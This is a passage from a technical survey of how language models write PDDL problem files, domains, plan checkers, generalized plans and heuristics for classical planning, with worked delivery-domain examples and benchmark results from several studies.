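A program that generates the problem file stays the same length whether there are 500 parcels or 50,000. The researchers compared the two methods on 270 problems in four domains, with short descriptions and up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children. Their strongest models made no mistakes when they wrote programs, even at the largest sizes, but their accuracy dropped sharply in some domains when they wrote the file directly. In Childsnack, two strong models writing directly still got 80% and 90% of the files right with 300 children, but neither could finish a file for 1,000. Writing a program can also introduce mistakes. In one Childsnack problem, the first group of children should have started with child 2, but Qwen2.5-Coder's program counted the groups from child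 1, so some children ended up at the wrong table.

Even a correct PDDL file can describe a problem too large for a planner to solve. On the biggest problems the planner often crashed or ran out of time, so Jiang, Huang and colleagues scored the generated files by comparing them with reference files instead of looking for plans. In a Blocksworld problem with 10,000 blocks, a planner that grounds the description must process about 100 million possible `stack` actions before it starts searching.

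## Can a language model write the PDDL domain itself?

Writing a PDDL domain is harder for a language model than writing only the problem file, because in the latter case a person has already chosen the predicates and described the actions. To write the domain, the model must choose which facts matter, define a predicate for each, and list every precondition and effect of every action, including those that people usually leave unsaid. For example, a dispatcher might say that a truck can drive from one depot to another, but the domain must also specify that the truck has to be at the first depot before the drive and is no longer there afterwards. A mistake in the domain can also affect every problem that uses it, rather than just one plan.

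### One missing line

Suppose a model writes the `drive` action of the delivery domain like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (truck-at ?t ?from)
  :effect (truck-at ?t ?to))
```

The delete effect `(not (truck-at ?t ?from))` is missing. The file still parses, and the planner finds a plan for bringing the parcel from B to A:

1. `drive truck1 a b`, after which the truck is at both A and B.
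2. `load parcel1 truck1 b`
3. `unload parcel1 truck1 a`, which the domain allows because the truck is still "at" A.

In the real world, the truck is at B when the plan calls for unloading at A. VAL still accepts the plan, as it does with a faulty problem file. An optimal planner is certain to return this plan because it is shorter than the correct one, which has four steps. The faulty `drive` works as it would in FF's delete relaxation, but FF uses the relaxation only to guide its search, whereas here it makes the plan itself wrong.

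A missing precondition causes a similar problem. If `load` doesn't require the parcel to be at the truck's location, the truck can load and unload it without leaving A. In plain STRIPS, leaving out a precondition or a delete effect can never make a solvable problem unsolvable, so the planner won't report a failure. A missing add effect is more likely to be noticed. If `load` doesn't put the parcel in the truck, no plan exists.

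### Writing one action at a time

The first well-known attempt with a large language model came from Kambhampati's group, where Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write a domain in five steps (*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, 2023).

1. The prompt describes the domain and one action in English. It also contains an example or two from Blocksworld and a list of the predicates defined so far, which is empty at first.
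2. GPT-4 writes the action's parameters, preconditions and effects. If it needs a new predicate, it defines one and explains it in English.
3. After the last action, GPT-4 goes through all the actions again with the full list of predicates. A predicate invented for opening a cupboard, for example, can remind it that some furniture has to be open before a robot can take things out.
4. VAL reports syntax errors, and GPT-4 corrects them.
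5. GPT-4 translates the domain into English. A person reads it and points out mistakes, also in English, and GPT-4 changes the PDDL.

Graduate students who knew PDDL counted the errors before any correction.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Errors by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 |

Only three of the 59 errors were syntax errors. Most of the others were missing or wrong conditions. For instance, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object without checking whether something was stacked on top of it. Nearly all the errors were in the household domain, which the researchers had designed. The other two are old competition domains that GPT-4 had probably seen in its training data.

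A person needed 59 messages to correct the 56 factual errors. With the corrected domains, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all the logistics tasks, compared with 15% and 0% for GPT-4 planning by itself. These results depend on a person finding every mistake. Still, correcting a domain once is less work than correcting every plan, which was the main argument for the method.

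### Comparing a domain with a reference

Expert review is slow, and experts can disagree, so Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, looked for an automatic test. They took existing domains, described each action in English, asked a model to rewrite the action in PDDL from that description, and compared the result with the original. In one example description, an aeroplane flies between airports and "will be in the new location" afterwards. The description doesn't mention that the aeroplane has left the old location, so the model has to supply the delete effect.

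Their first measure counts the preconditions and effects that appear in only one of the two versions. They consider it a poor measure because it can count a harmless difference the same as a serious one. In the delivery domain, the missing delete effect in `drive` counts as one difference. Adding `(truck-at ?t ?x)` to the effects of `load` also counts as one, though it changes nothing because the truck has to be there already.

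Their second measure, heuristic domain equivalence, compares plans. A planner produces plans for the same problem in both domains, and VAL checks each plan in the other domain. Let $P$ be the plans from the reference domain and $P'$ those from the generated one. In the version that James Oswald and colleagues used in 2026, the score for a problem is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{plans in } P \text{ valid in the generated domain}}{|P|} + \frac{\text{plans in } P' \text{ valid in the reference}}{|P'|}\right).$$

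A low first fraction means the generated domain is too restrictive, and a low second fraction means it is too permissive. With the faulty `drive` and only the shortest plan from each domain, the correct four-step plan also works in the faulty domain, but the faulty domain's three-step plan fails in the correct one, so the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 50\%$. Testing only whether the correct plan works in the faulty domain would not have revealed the error.

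In 2024, the best of seven models, Llama 2 70B, wrote valid PDDL 94% of the time, but only 25% of its actions passed the plan comparison. In 44% of cases the planner found no plan. The task was easier than writing a whole domain, because the model received the list of predicates and had to write only one action in an otherwise intact domain.

### Repairing a domain

A syntax checker can't find a missing delete effect, so automatic repair needs another source of information. NL2Plan (Elliot Gestrin, Marco Kuhlmann and Jendrik Seipp, 2024) relies mainly on the language model itself. From a short text describing both the domain and the problem, the model extracts the types and actions in stages, then writes out each action and the problem file. A language model also reviews the actions using a checklist that includes whether any necessary effect is missing. A classical planner then searches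 for a plan.

Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues, also in 2024, used an environment, a program that implements the true rules and can check whether a sequence of actions is possible. Their method compares the generated domain with the environment by trying random sequences of actions. The faulty domain, for example, allows the truck to drive from A to B twice in a row. The environment rejects the second drive, which shows the model that the truck is no longer at A. Random sequences are useful even when the planner finds no plan to test.

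The drawback is that somebody must already have a program with the right rules. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) required less: five example problems, each with one or two known plans, and landmarks for those problems. A landmark here is a set of actions, and every correct plan must contain at least one of them. Checking the known plans wouldn't expose the faulty `drive`, because the four-step plan still works. Checking the landmarks would, because every correct plan includes a drive from B to A and the three-step plan doesn't.

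They tested eight domains, some of them new, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5 mini had the following results.

| Feedback | Average score | Perfect scores (out of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17 |
| Known plans | 64% | 31 |
| Landmarks | 71% | 35 |
| Both, with a search over possible corrections | 71% | 34 |

Feedback helped, and landmarks alone did as well as the most elaborate method, but only about one attempt in five produced a perfect domain. Oswald and colleagues emphasise that the most elaborate method reached a perfect score at least once in every domain. In one of two domains based on the game Pac-Man, however, it did so in only one of 20 attempts, and identifying that attempt required a reference domain.

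### Which pipeline works best?

*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) compares three ways of writing a domain, using about 100 domains and nine language models from 2024 and 2025. The model writes the whole domain at once, writes one action at a time, or uses the paper's own method, GRAN2PLAN, in which it writes each action's parameters, then its preconditions, then its effects. Each method allows up to three rounds of corrections based on messages from a PDDL parser.

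The figures are F1 scores, averaged over the nine models, for how well the parts of each action matched the reference. F1 falls both when a model leaves something out and when it adds something wrong.

| Method | Parses at first | Parses after corrections | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain at once | 32% | 87% | 57% | 61% |
| One action at a time | 65% | 93% | 64% | 70% |
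| GRAN2PLAN | 61% | 93% | 64% | 70% |

GRAN2PLAN needed about 2.5 times as many model calls as writing one action at a time and was no better, so the simpler method seems better. Preconditions were harder to get right than effects with all three methods, probably because people usually say what an action does and leave its conditions implied. Corrections mostly fixed the form of the file. The model saw only the faulty PDDL and the error message, not the original description, so it could remove an error by changing the meaning.

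The researchers also tested an NL2Plan-style review, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the domain. The score for preconditions fell from 66% to 61% when the same model reviewed its own actions, and to 55% when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested changes to 81% of the actions, and the reviewers often suggested removing necessary conditions. *PDDL-ART* (2026) warns of a similar problem in robotics. Its system builds a domain from a single demonstration of a task and uses a vision-language model to check whether predicates hold, but these checks can introduce errors into correct parts of the file.

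### New domains

*ALPSBench*, by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, uses 24 new handwritten domains to keep models from relying on ones they remember. The settings include a campfire, a pizzeria and a vertical farm, and the reference files are private. The model receives the types and predicates and has to write the actions. This study and the comparison of pipelines were both part of an ICAPS workshop in June 2026.

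The best models wrote files that nearly always parsed, and the planner could usually find plans for them. But by the plan comparison, no model got more than five of the 16 easy and medium domains right. The eight hard domains, which use features such as conditional effects, were tested with a simpler version of the comparison on four problems each. At best, plans from the generated and reference domains were each valid in the other domain for 34% of these problems. The most common fault was that the generated domain was too permissive, usually because it was missing some preconditions.

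ALPSBench also contains 360 questions about actions, some with a fault planted by the researchers and others left unchanged. Without worked examples, the models named a precondition or effect that didn't belong 55% of the time, but a missing one only 45% of the time. On the yes-or-no questions, they reported a fault in 29% of the cases where there was none, which may explain why they remove things that should stay when they review actions.

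The results probably understate what is possible now. The strongest models in this test were in the class of GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, with reasoning limited to 8,192 tokens. None of these studies of domain writing included GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which did well on simple problem files.

### An agent with tools

*PDDLCoder* gives the model more freedom. The model receives descriptions of the domain and a problem, which name the actions but give no predicates, preconditions or effects. In up to 50 steps, it creates and edits files and chooses when to call VAL, run a planner or ask for a review of the plan. The reviewer is a second call to the language model that includes the English descriptions and the plan but not the PDDL, so it judges whether the plan makes sense without being influenced by how the file is written. Such a reviewer might well notice that the three-step plan unloads the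 parcel at a depot the truck has left.

The researchers tested the system on 106 problems from four domains: Hanoi, Elevator, Satellite, and Ring and Peg, a new domain in which a robot sorts coloured rings. A final plan counted only if it worked in a simulator of the true domain. All the systems in the table used DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| System | Solved, all domains | Solved, Ring and Peg |
|---|---|---|
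| PDDLCoder | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 68.9% | 40.0% |
| The same tools in a fixed order | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| NL2Plan | 45.3% | 33.3% |
| The model planning directly | 74.5% | 96.7% |

Reviewing plans helped a great deal, but reviewing actions had made results worse in the test with Gemini. NL2Plan often failed because an early mistake, such as an invalid action name, could not be corrected later.

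On the one new domain, direct planning did much better than NL2Plan and slightly better than PDDLCoder. Direct planning failed on problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem. PDDLCoder also depends heavily on the model. It solved 61% of the problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout. Each system had one attempt per problem. PDDLCoder wrote a new domain for each problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these domains would work for other problems.

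### What each test can miss

Researchers have used at least five tests to judge a generated domain. The table shows the result each test would give for the faulty `drive`, assuming the rest of the delivery domain is correct.

| Test | Result for the faulty `drive` | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A planner finds a plan | Passes | Any domain that is too permissive |
| Comparing parts with a reference | 100% for preconditions, 89% for effects | How much a given part matters |
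| Comparing plans with a reference | 50% | Faults that don't affect the plans compared |
| Running the plan in a simulator | Fails for the parcel at B | Faults that don't affect the problem at hand |
| An expert reads the file | Fails if the expert notices | Whatever the expert overlooks |

The first and weakest test, which is still in use, is whether a planner can solve problems with the generated domain. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe LLM-DMGR, a system in which the model revises a domain until a planner finds a plan for one sample problem. They then count how many of ten other problems a planner can solve with the finished domain. Across ten competition domains, the average was 95% with DeepSeek v4 Flash and 93% with GPT-5 mini, against 88% and 79% for the method of Mahdavi and colleagues. In Movie,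 one of the ten, LLM-DMGR's domains contained only 85% of the reference's effects, yet the planner was still counted as solving every problem. Some of the missing effects may have been harmless, but this test can't show whether they were.

Running plans in a simulator is much better, although whether it reveals a fault depends on the problem. If the parcel starts in the truck at A and has to go to B, the faulty domain produces the right plan, which is to drive to B and unload. The fault shows up only when the truck has to return.

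Comparing plans can catch faults in both directions, but it can also penalise a reasonable choice. The delivery domain allows a pointless drive from A to A. If a model ruled this out, some of the reference's plans would fail in the model's domain and its score would drop. The comparison also requires matching names for actions and predicates, so the model is usually given these in advance. Someone who needs a domain for a new warehouse has no reference and usually no simulator, so they have to read the file and check the resulting plans for mistakes.

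## What does a checker or simulator add to a language model that plans?

Researchers often use VAL to grade a language model's plans after an experiment. They can also run it while the model is still working, so that the model gets a chance to replace a plan that fails. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model reads the domain and the problem and writes a plan.
2. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is valid, the system returns it.
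3. If the plan fails, the system sends the model the checker's error message.
4. The model writes a new plan. The loop continues until a plan passes or the system reaches a limit, such as 15 rounds.

In the truck and parcel example, the first error message might show that the plan is missing the loading step and the second that the revised plan is missing the unloading step, after which the third plan passes.

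### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that likened language models to retrieval systems, also proposed the best-known form of this loop. Several checkers, called critics, examine each plan. Hard critics such as VAL test whether the plan is correct, and a plan has to pass all of them. Soft critics judge style or preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller merges the critics' comments into one prompt. People help write the domain and clarify the problem, but they stay out of the loop because repeated prompting would take too much of their time and their hints could steer the model to the answer.

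Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a language model paired with a checker on problems the planner can solve. They argue for the pairing on other problems, because a planner accepts only what its input language can express, whereas the pairing needs only a way to test a finished plan. Tests are also easy to combine, so one program can check a budget and another a timetable. They compare this to mission planning at NASA, where each reviewer can at best declare "no objection" to a plan. This argument still holds even though models have become much better at planning unaided.

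### What the loop guarantees

If a system returns only plans that a sound checker accepts, all of them are valid under the checker's description of the world, and a bad language model only makes the system return fewer plans. But those plans may still fail if the description is wrong. With the faulty `drive` action from the previous section, VAL would accept the wrong three-step plan and the loop would end.

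The loop also doesn't guarantee that the model will find a plan. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt had the same independent probability $p = 0.4$ of producing a valid plan, 15 attempts would produce at least one 99.95% of the time. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems, asking the same question again until VAL accepted an answer. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with one attempt, 68 with up to 15 and 72 with up to 25. These results fall short of the formula because GPT-4 had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others, and asking again does little for the second group. Running out of attempts also doesn't prove that a problem has no solution.

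### Do the error messages help?

Kambhampati and colleagues report that feedback from VAL raised the success rate to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds, and to 70% in Logistics. In Mystery Blocksworld the success rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the same group paired the reasoning model o1-preview with a checker. Its success rate on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% unaided to 98.2% within seven rounds.

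These figures compare one attempt with many, so they don't show whether the error messages matter. Stechly and colleagues separated the effect of the error messages from that of extra attempts. Besides Blocksworld, they tested the Game of 24, where four numbers must be combined arithmetically to make 24, and graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each.

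| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Sound checker, says only "wrong" | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| Sound checker, reports first error | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| Sound checker, reports all errors | 83 | 6 | 34 | |
| 15 fresh attempts, no feedback | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
| 25 fresh attempts, no feedback | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |
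| GPT-4 checks itself | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. This holds for three of the four tasks. But in Blocksworld, the model solved 19 more problems when the checker reported the first error than it did with 15 fresh attempts, so the content of the feedback mattered there. Fresh attempts do have the advantage of shorter prompts, because they don't include a history of failed plans.

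Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, ran the loop of proposing and checking plans for up to ten rounds on scheduling tasks written in English. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3% to 40% in planning trips between cities, from 56% to 83% in finding meeting times, and from 8% to 24% on a harder travel benchmark. With a smaller model, reporting one error at a time worked about as well as listing them all, and reporting only that the plan had failed worked less well.

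Another experiment removed rejected options from the prompt. For example, a flat that requires a seven-night stay can't be part of any valid plan for a five-night trip. Once the checker rejects the flat, an ordinary program deletes it from the list so that the model can't choose it again. This raised GPT-4o's result on the travel benchmark from 21% to 36% in a separate run.

### Can a model check its own plans?

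If a model could check plans reliably, the loop of writing and checking plans would need no outside checker. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) was the first careful test of this, and its results were discouraging. GPT-4 both wrote and judged plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. It solved 55, compared with 40 when it had one attempt and 88 when VAL judged the plans. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong. This rate overstates how often it approves wrong plans, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so nearly all final plans were approved ones.

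Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4's checking separately on 500 Blocksworld plans. It approved 19% of the wrong plans and rejected 15% of the right ones. If a model keeps proposing wrong plans, a checker that approves 19% of them will accept one within five rounds about 64% of the time. In graph colouring, GPT-4 instead rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded right answers and did worse than a single attempt.

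Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (December 2025). They mainly used an October 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two Blocksworld experiments differ in several ways.

| | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Problems | 100 | 600 |
| Language of the prompts | English | PDDL |
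| Solved examples for planning | 1 | 16 |
| Instructions for checking | Judge the plan, in any form | Check every action in turn |
| Success in one attempt | 40% | 49.8% |
| Success with self-checking | 55% | 89.3% |
| Success with VAL | 88% | 91.5% |

The new checking prompt includes the PDDL domain. For each action, it tells the model to look up the preconditions, test whether they hold, and write out the resulting state without skipping a step. This is VAL's procedure, carried out in text. The 89.3% result also relies on worked examples of checking and a majority vote among five checks. With a single check, the result was 85.5%.

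Further experiments suggest that the prompt accounts for most of the gain. On 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, self-checking with the full instructions, but without examples or voting, raised Gemini's success rate from 56% to 80%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the domain and the three instructions for each action, the rate rose only to 64%. When they also stopped asking the model to verify each action, the gain was about one point. They then gave Gemini prompts from the earlier studies. With prompts in English, self-checking raised the rate from 18.5% to 19.2%, much as the sceptics would have predicted. With prompts in PDDL and step-by-step reasoning, it raised the rate from 39% to 65%.

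The benefit of self-checking also depends on the model. It added about 21 points for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't help the smaller Gemma 2 27B in Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues did not try the new prompt on the original GPT-4, so it's unclear exactly how much of the difference between the studies is due to the model. None of these self-checking studies used a reasoning model, which may already check many of its steps while planning.

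The older warning about reliability still applies, because approving wrong plans remained the most common error in the 2025 experiments. When a loop with VAL fails, it ends without a plan, so the user knows that it failed, whereas a wrong plan that the model has approved looks like a success. Bohnet and colleagues reply that most tasks of interest, such as planning a holiday, have no perfect checker. That is fair, but their experiments all used domains with a PDDL description, where VAL could have done the checking. A model planning a holiday would have no list of preconditions to look up.

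### Which plans can a transformer learn to check?

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied theoretically whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. They proved that the answer depends on the domain.

The favourable case is a "well-formed" domain, in which every effect of an action changes something. An action never adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. The delivery domain is well-formed if one rules out the pointless drives from A to A. To find out whether a fact holds after a plan, it is then enough to calculate

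$$\text{initial value} + \text{number of adds} - \text{number of deletes},$$

where the initial value is 1 if the fact was true at the start and 0 otherwise. After the truck drives to B, loads and drives back, the value for `truck-at truck1 a` is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the truck is at A. A transformer can learn this kind of counting in a way that carries over to longer plans and to more objects. Domains without delete effects are also learnable, because a fact holds if it was true at the start or if any action has added it.

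Counting fails if actions can be redundant. Suppose a plan can press "on" when a lamp is already lit. After "on, on, off" the lamp is off, but the formula gives $0 + 2 - 1 = 1$. The network has to find the last action that affected the lamp, and Sarrof and colleagues show that in some STRIPS domains a transformer is not expected to learn this for longer plans. Conditional effects can be harder still. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours, so the checker has to know whether the number of presses affecting each light was odd or even.

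To test the theory, they trained small networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. The networks did well on the longer plans in well-formed domains, but accuracy fell with length in a STRIPS domain with redundant actions. In Lights Out with conditional effects, they did no better than guessing. Rewriting that domain with a separate action for each combination of lights removed the problem. Many standard benchmarks are well-formed, including the usual version of Blocksworld.

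These networks had to judge the plan immediately after reading it. A model that writes out the state after every action, as in the experiments by Bohnet and colleagues, needs only the latest state to check the next action. Writing out the states may therefore avoid the limits that Sarrof and colleagues proved, though the model can still make a mistake at any step.

### A simulator as a tool

A checker tests a finished plan, while a simulator lets the model see the result of each action before choosing the next. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator with seven commands, which let a language model load a problem, see the current state, list the possible actions, carry out one action, start again, review its past actions and check a complete plan.

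The test used 102 Blocksworld problems from the planning competition, with 180 seconds for each. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one chosen to limit costs.

| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward (LAMA, first plan) | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | |
| Haiku, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku with the simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

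With the simulator, the system solved three more problems but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Each problem was run only once, so the difference of three may be due to chance. The method without the simulator also tested its plans, and whenever one was invalid, it asked Haiku again from scratch without telling it what had gone wrong. The experiment therefore measures what step-by-step feedback adds to repeated guessing.

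Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the model received. A failing test points a programmer to a fault, but the simulator reports only that an action was possible and what the state now is. The model had to judge its own progress toward the goal and did so poorly. It wrongly declared six problems unsolvable or gave up on them, yet it solved four of them when it wrote whole plans instead. The researchers suggest including a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance to the goal in the simulator's replies, which would test this explanation.

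The time limit may also have played a part. Every action requires another exchange with the simulator, so long plans are slow even without mistakes. On one problem, Haiku with the simulator found a 186-action plan that both Fast Downward and Haiku without the simulator had missed, but this took at least 108 of the 180 seconds allowed. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a stronger model would use the simulator better. Haiku 4.5 was the weakest model in the sliding-puzzle tests described earlier.

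### A planner as a tool

Instead of a simulator, a system can give the model a planner that does the search. Saraiva and Kirste, who presented such a system at the June 2026 ICAPS workshop, note that models often make mistakes when they write a whole planning problem as text in one go. In their system, the model builds the problem step by step through commands, then calls existing planning engines to find the plan.

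Planners can also repair part of a plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system in which one model chooses among many specialised components. Several are ordinary programs that run without model calls and can swap an action's arguments, reorder actions, or remove any actions after the goal is reached. Another component uses Fast Downward to fill the gaps in an incomplete plan. For example, if a plan goes straight from driving to B to unloading at A, the planner can work out the missing loading and the drive back.

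*GAVEL* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. Its validator simulates a plan on a model of the robot's surroundings and corrects errors with an obvious fix. If the robot tries to grasp an object too far away, the program inserts a move towards it. If the object is in a closed container, it inserts a move to the container and an action to open it. The language model receives only the remaining errors. Because one repair can cause another error, the program keeps the best plan so far and stops if a repair leads back to an earlier plan.

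Calling a planner makes most sense where the PDDL description is already correct. Seipp, whose group compared frontier models with LAMA, wrote in the abstract of his talk at the same workshop that using a language model as the planner "is still rarely the best choice". The results of Göbel and colleagues suggest one way to combine the two, which is to run the planner first and call the model only if the planner fails. Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 of the 102 problems, and Haiku with the simulator solved four of these. The combination would therefore have solved 91 problems, with up to three extra minutes for each of the 15.

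## Can a language model write the heuristic or the planner?

The loops in the previous section call the language model again for every new problem. The model can instead write code once, for one domain or for all of them, and that code can then run on any number of problems. The code can be a heuristic for an existing search algorithm. A bad heuristic slows the search down, and one that wrongly marks a state as a dead end can make it miss a plan, but the search still checks every precondition, so the plans it returns are valid. The code can also be a program that generates plans directly. This is often much faster than search, but a validator must check the plans.

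### One program for a whole domain

Researchers call a program that solves every problem in a domain a generalized plan. For the delivery domain with a single truck, it could look like this:

```
def get_plan(objects, init, goal):
    truck, here = next((a[1], a[2]) for a in init if a[0] == "truck-at")
    place = {a[1]: a[2] for a in init if a[0] == "parcel-at"}
    plan = []
    for _, parcel, dest in goal:
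        start = place[parcel]
        if start == dest:
            continue
        if here != start:
            plan.append(f"(drive {truck} {here} {start})")
        plan.append(f"(load {parcel} {truck} {start})")
        plan.append(f"(drive {truck} {start} {dest})")
        plan.append(f"(unload {parcel} {truck} {dest})")
        here = dest
    return plan
```

The program delivers the parcels one at a time and never searches, so a thousand parcels would take it a fraction of a second. It makes a separate trip for each parcel, as SHOP does with the `deliver` method. The program crashes if a parcel starts in the truck, a case the SHOP2 method also missed.

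Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write such programs. GPT-4 received the domain and two example problems, summarised the domain, proposed a strategy "without using search", and turned it into a Python function. The researchers ran the function on up to ten training problems. If it crashed, ran too long, wrote malformed actions or produced a plan that VAL rejected, GPT-4 received the error and could correct the code up to four times. The table shows the share of new, mostly larger problems solved, averaged over ten conversations per domain. PG3 is an older program that learns lists of rules from training problems.

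| Domain | GPT-4 | Without corrections | With names removed | PG3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100% | 62% | 11% | 100% |
| Delivery (newspapers) | 90% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Gripper | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Ferry | 80% | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Heavy | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Spanner | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Miconic | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A program nearly always solved either all the test problems in a domain or none, so restarting the conversation a few times and keeping the best program would have raised the scores. In Heavy, a domain where items are stacked in a box, the heaviest item has to go in first. PG3's rules can compare two items but can't express "heaviest of all", which is easy to write in Python. In Spanner, GPT-4's program didn't account for the worker being unable to walk back. Where the programs worked, they were much faster than LAMA, largely because they don't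 ground the problem.

GPT-4's collapse without names means that it got most of its strategies from words like "ferry" and "ball", and few from the preconditions and effects. Other researchers found a similar collapse when models of that period wrote plans themselves.

### Shorter plans

Later work changed how the model arrives at the program. Katharina Stein and colleagues presented a method at ICAPS 2026 in which the model reflects on its strategy and refines it. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) aims for shorter plans. It keeps a collection of programs and scores each by the average length of its plans on five to ten training problems, with a large penalty for each problem the program fails. It shows GPT-4o several of the better programs with their scores and errors, and asks for a new program that combines and improves on them. After every ten new programs it keeps the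 best ten, and it stops after ten rounds. Such a system might replace the delivery program above with one that loads every parcel at B before driving back.

The GenePlan experiments covered eight domains, two of them new, with 30 problems each. A plan's score was the length of the best plan that any method found, divided by the plan's own length. GenePlan averaged 0.91. LAMA, with 30 minutes per problem to improve its plans, averaged 0.93, and programs that GPT-4o wrote without evolution averaged 0.64. GenePlan was clearly behind LAMA in only one domain, the new one about running a research group (0.71 against 1.00). With the names removed, GenePlan solved no problems.

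GenePlan's evolution cost $1.82 per domain and took about 11 minutes, after which a plan took half a second on average. Whether this saves time depends on how slow the classical planner is. In the new trading domain, where LAMA took more than six minutes per problem, GenePlan had taken less total time after two problems. In Hiking, where LAMA took under three seconds, GenePlan would need 355 problems to make up the time spent on evolution.

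### When no simple program exists

Some domains have no fast program that solves every problem. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like planning in general, so most computer scientists believe no fast program can solve all its puzzles. A program can still solve Sokoban by searching, but then it is another planner, and probably a worse one than Fast Downward. When Murray and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a Sokoban program, it wrote a search algorithm that solved none of the problems, while Fast Downward solved most of them within 30 minutes.

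It would be useful to know in advance whether a domain has a simple program. Silver and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified Sokoban as having none, but that answer could have come from its training data. GPT-4 did not identify that the same is true of Slitherlink, a less famous puzzle about drawing a closed loop.

### Twenty-five heuristics in Python

A heuristic only has to guide the search, not solve the problem, so it can help in domains that no simple program can solve. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a deliberately simple procedure in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*.

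1. The prompt contains the PDDL domain, the smallest and largest training problems, and two worked examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics, each with a heuristic in Python. It also shows how the planner stores states and lists common mistakes, such as returning zero for a state that isn't a goal.
2. The researchers send the same prompt 25 times, with a setting that makes the answers vary.
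3. Each heuristic guides a greedy best-first search on 99 training problems, with five minutes per problem.
4. The heuristic that solves the most training problems wins, and speed breaks ties.
5. The winner guides the same search on 90 test problems, with the usual 30 minutes and 8 GiB.

The model gets no feedback on how its heuristics performed. The test problems were much larger than the training problems. The largest Blocksworld test problem had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. The heuristics ran in Pyperplan, a Python teaching planner that is far slower than Fast Downward, which is written in C++. Across eight domains, the totals out of 720 were as follows.

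| Heuristic | Planner | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (breadth-first search) | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |
| FF | Fast Downward | 295 |
| $h_{\text{add}}$ | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Learned from solved problems | Fast Downward | 371 |

The last row shows the strongest existing method for learning a heuristic for one domain. R1's heuristics matched it and cost about 77 cents per domain. Their lead over $h_{\text{add}}$ came entirely from Blocksworld and Spanner, where they solved 136 problems and $h_{\text{add}}$ solved 74. In the other six domains, $h_{\text{add}}$ solved 250 problems and R1's heuristics solved 237, though R1's heuristics ran in a slower planner. In Floortile, they solved only four problems, while FF solved ten in the same planner.

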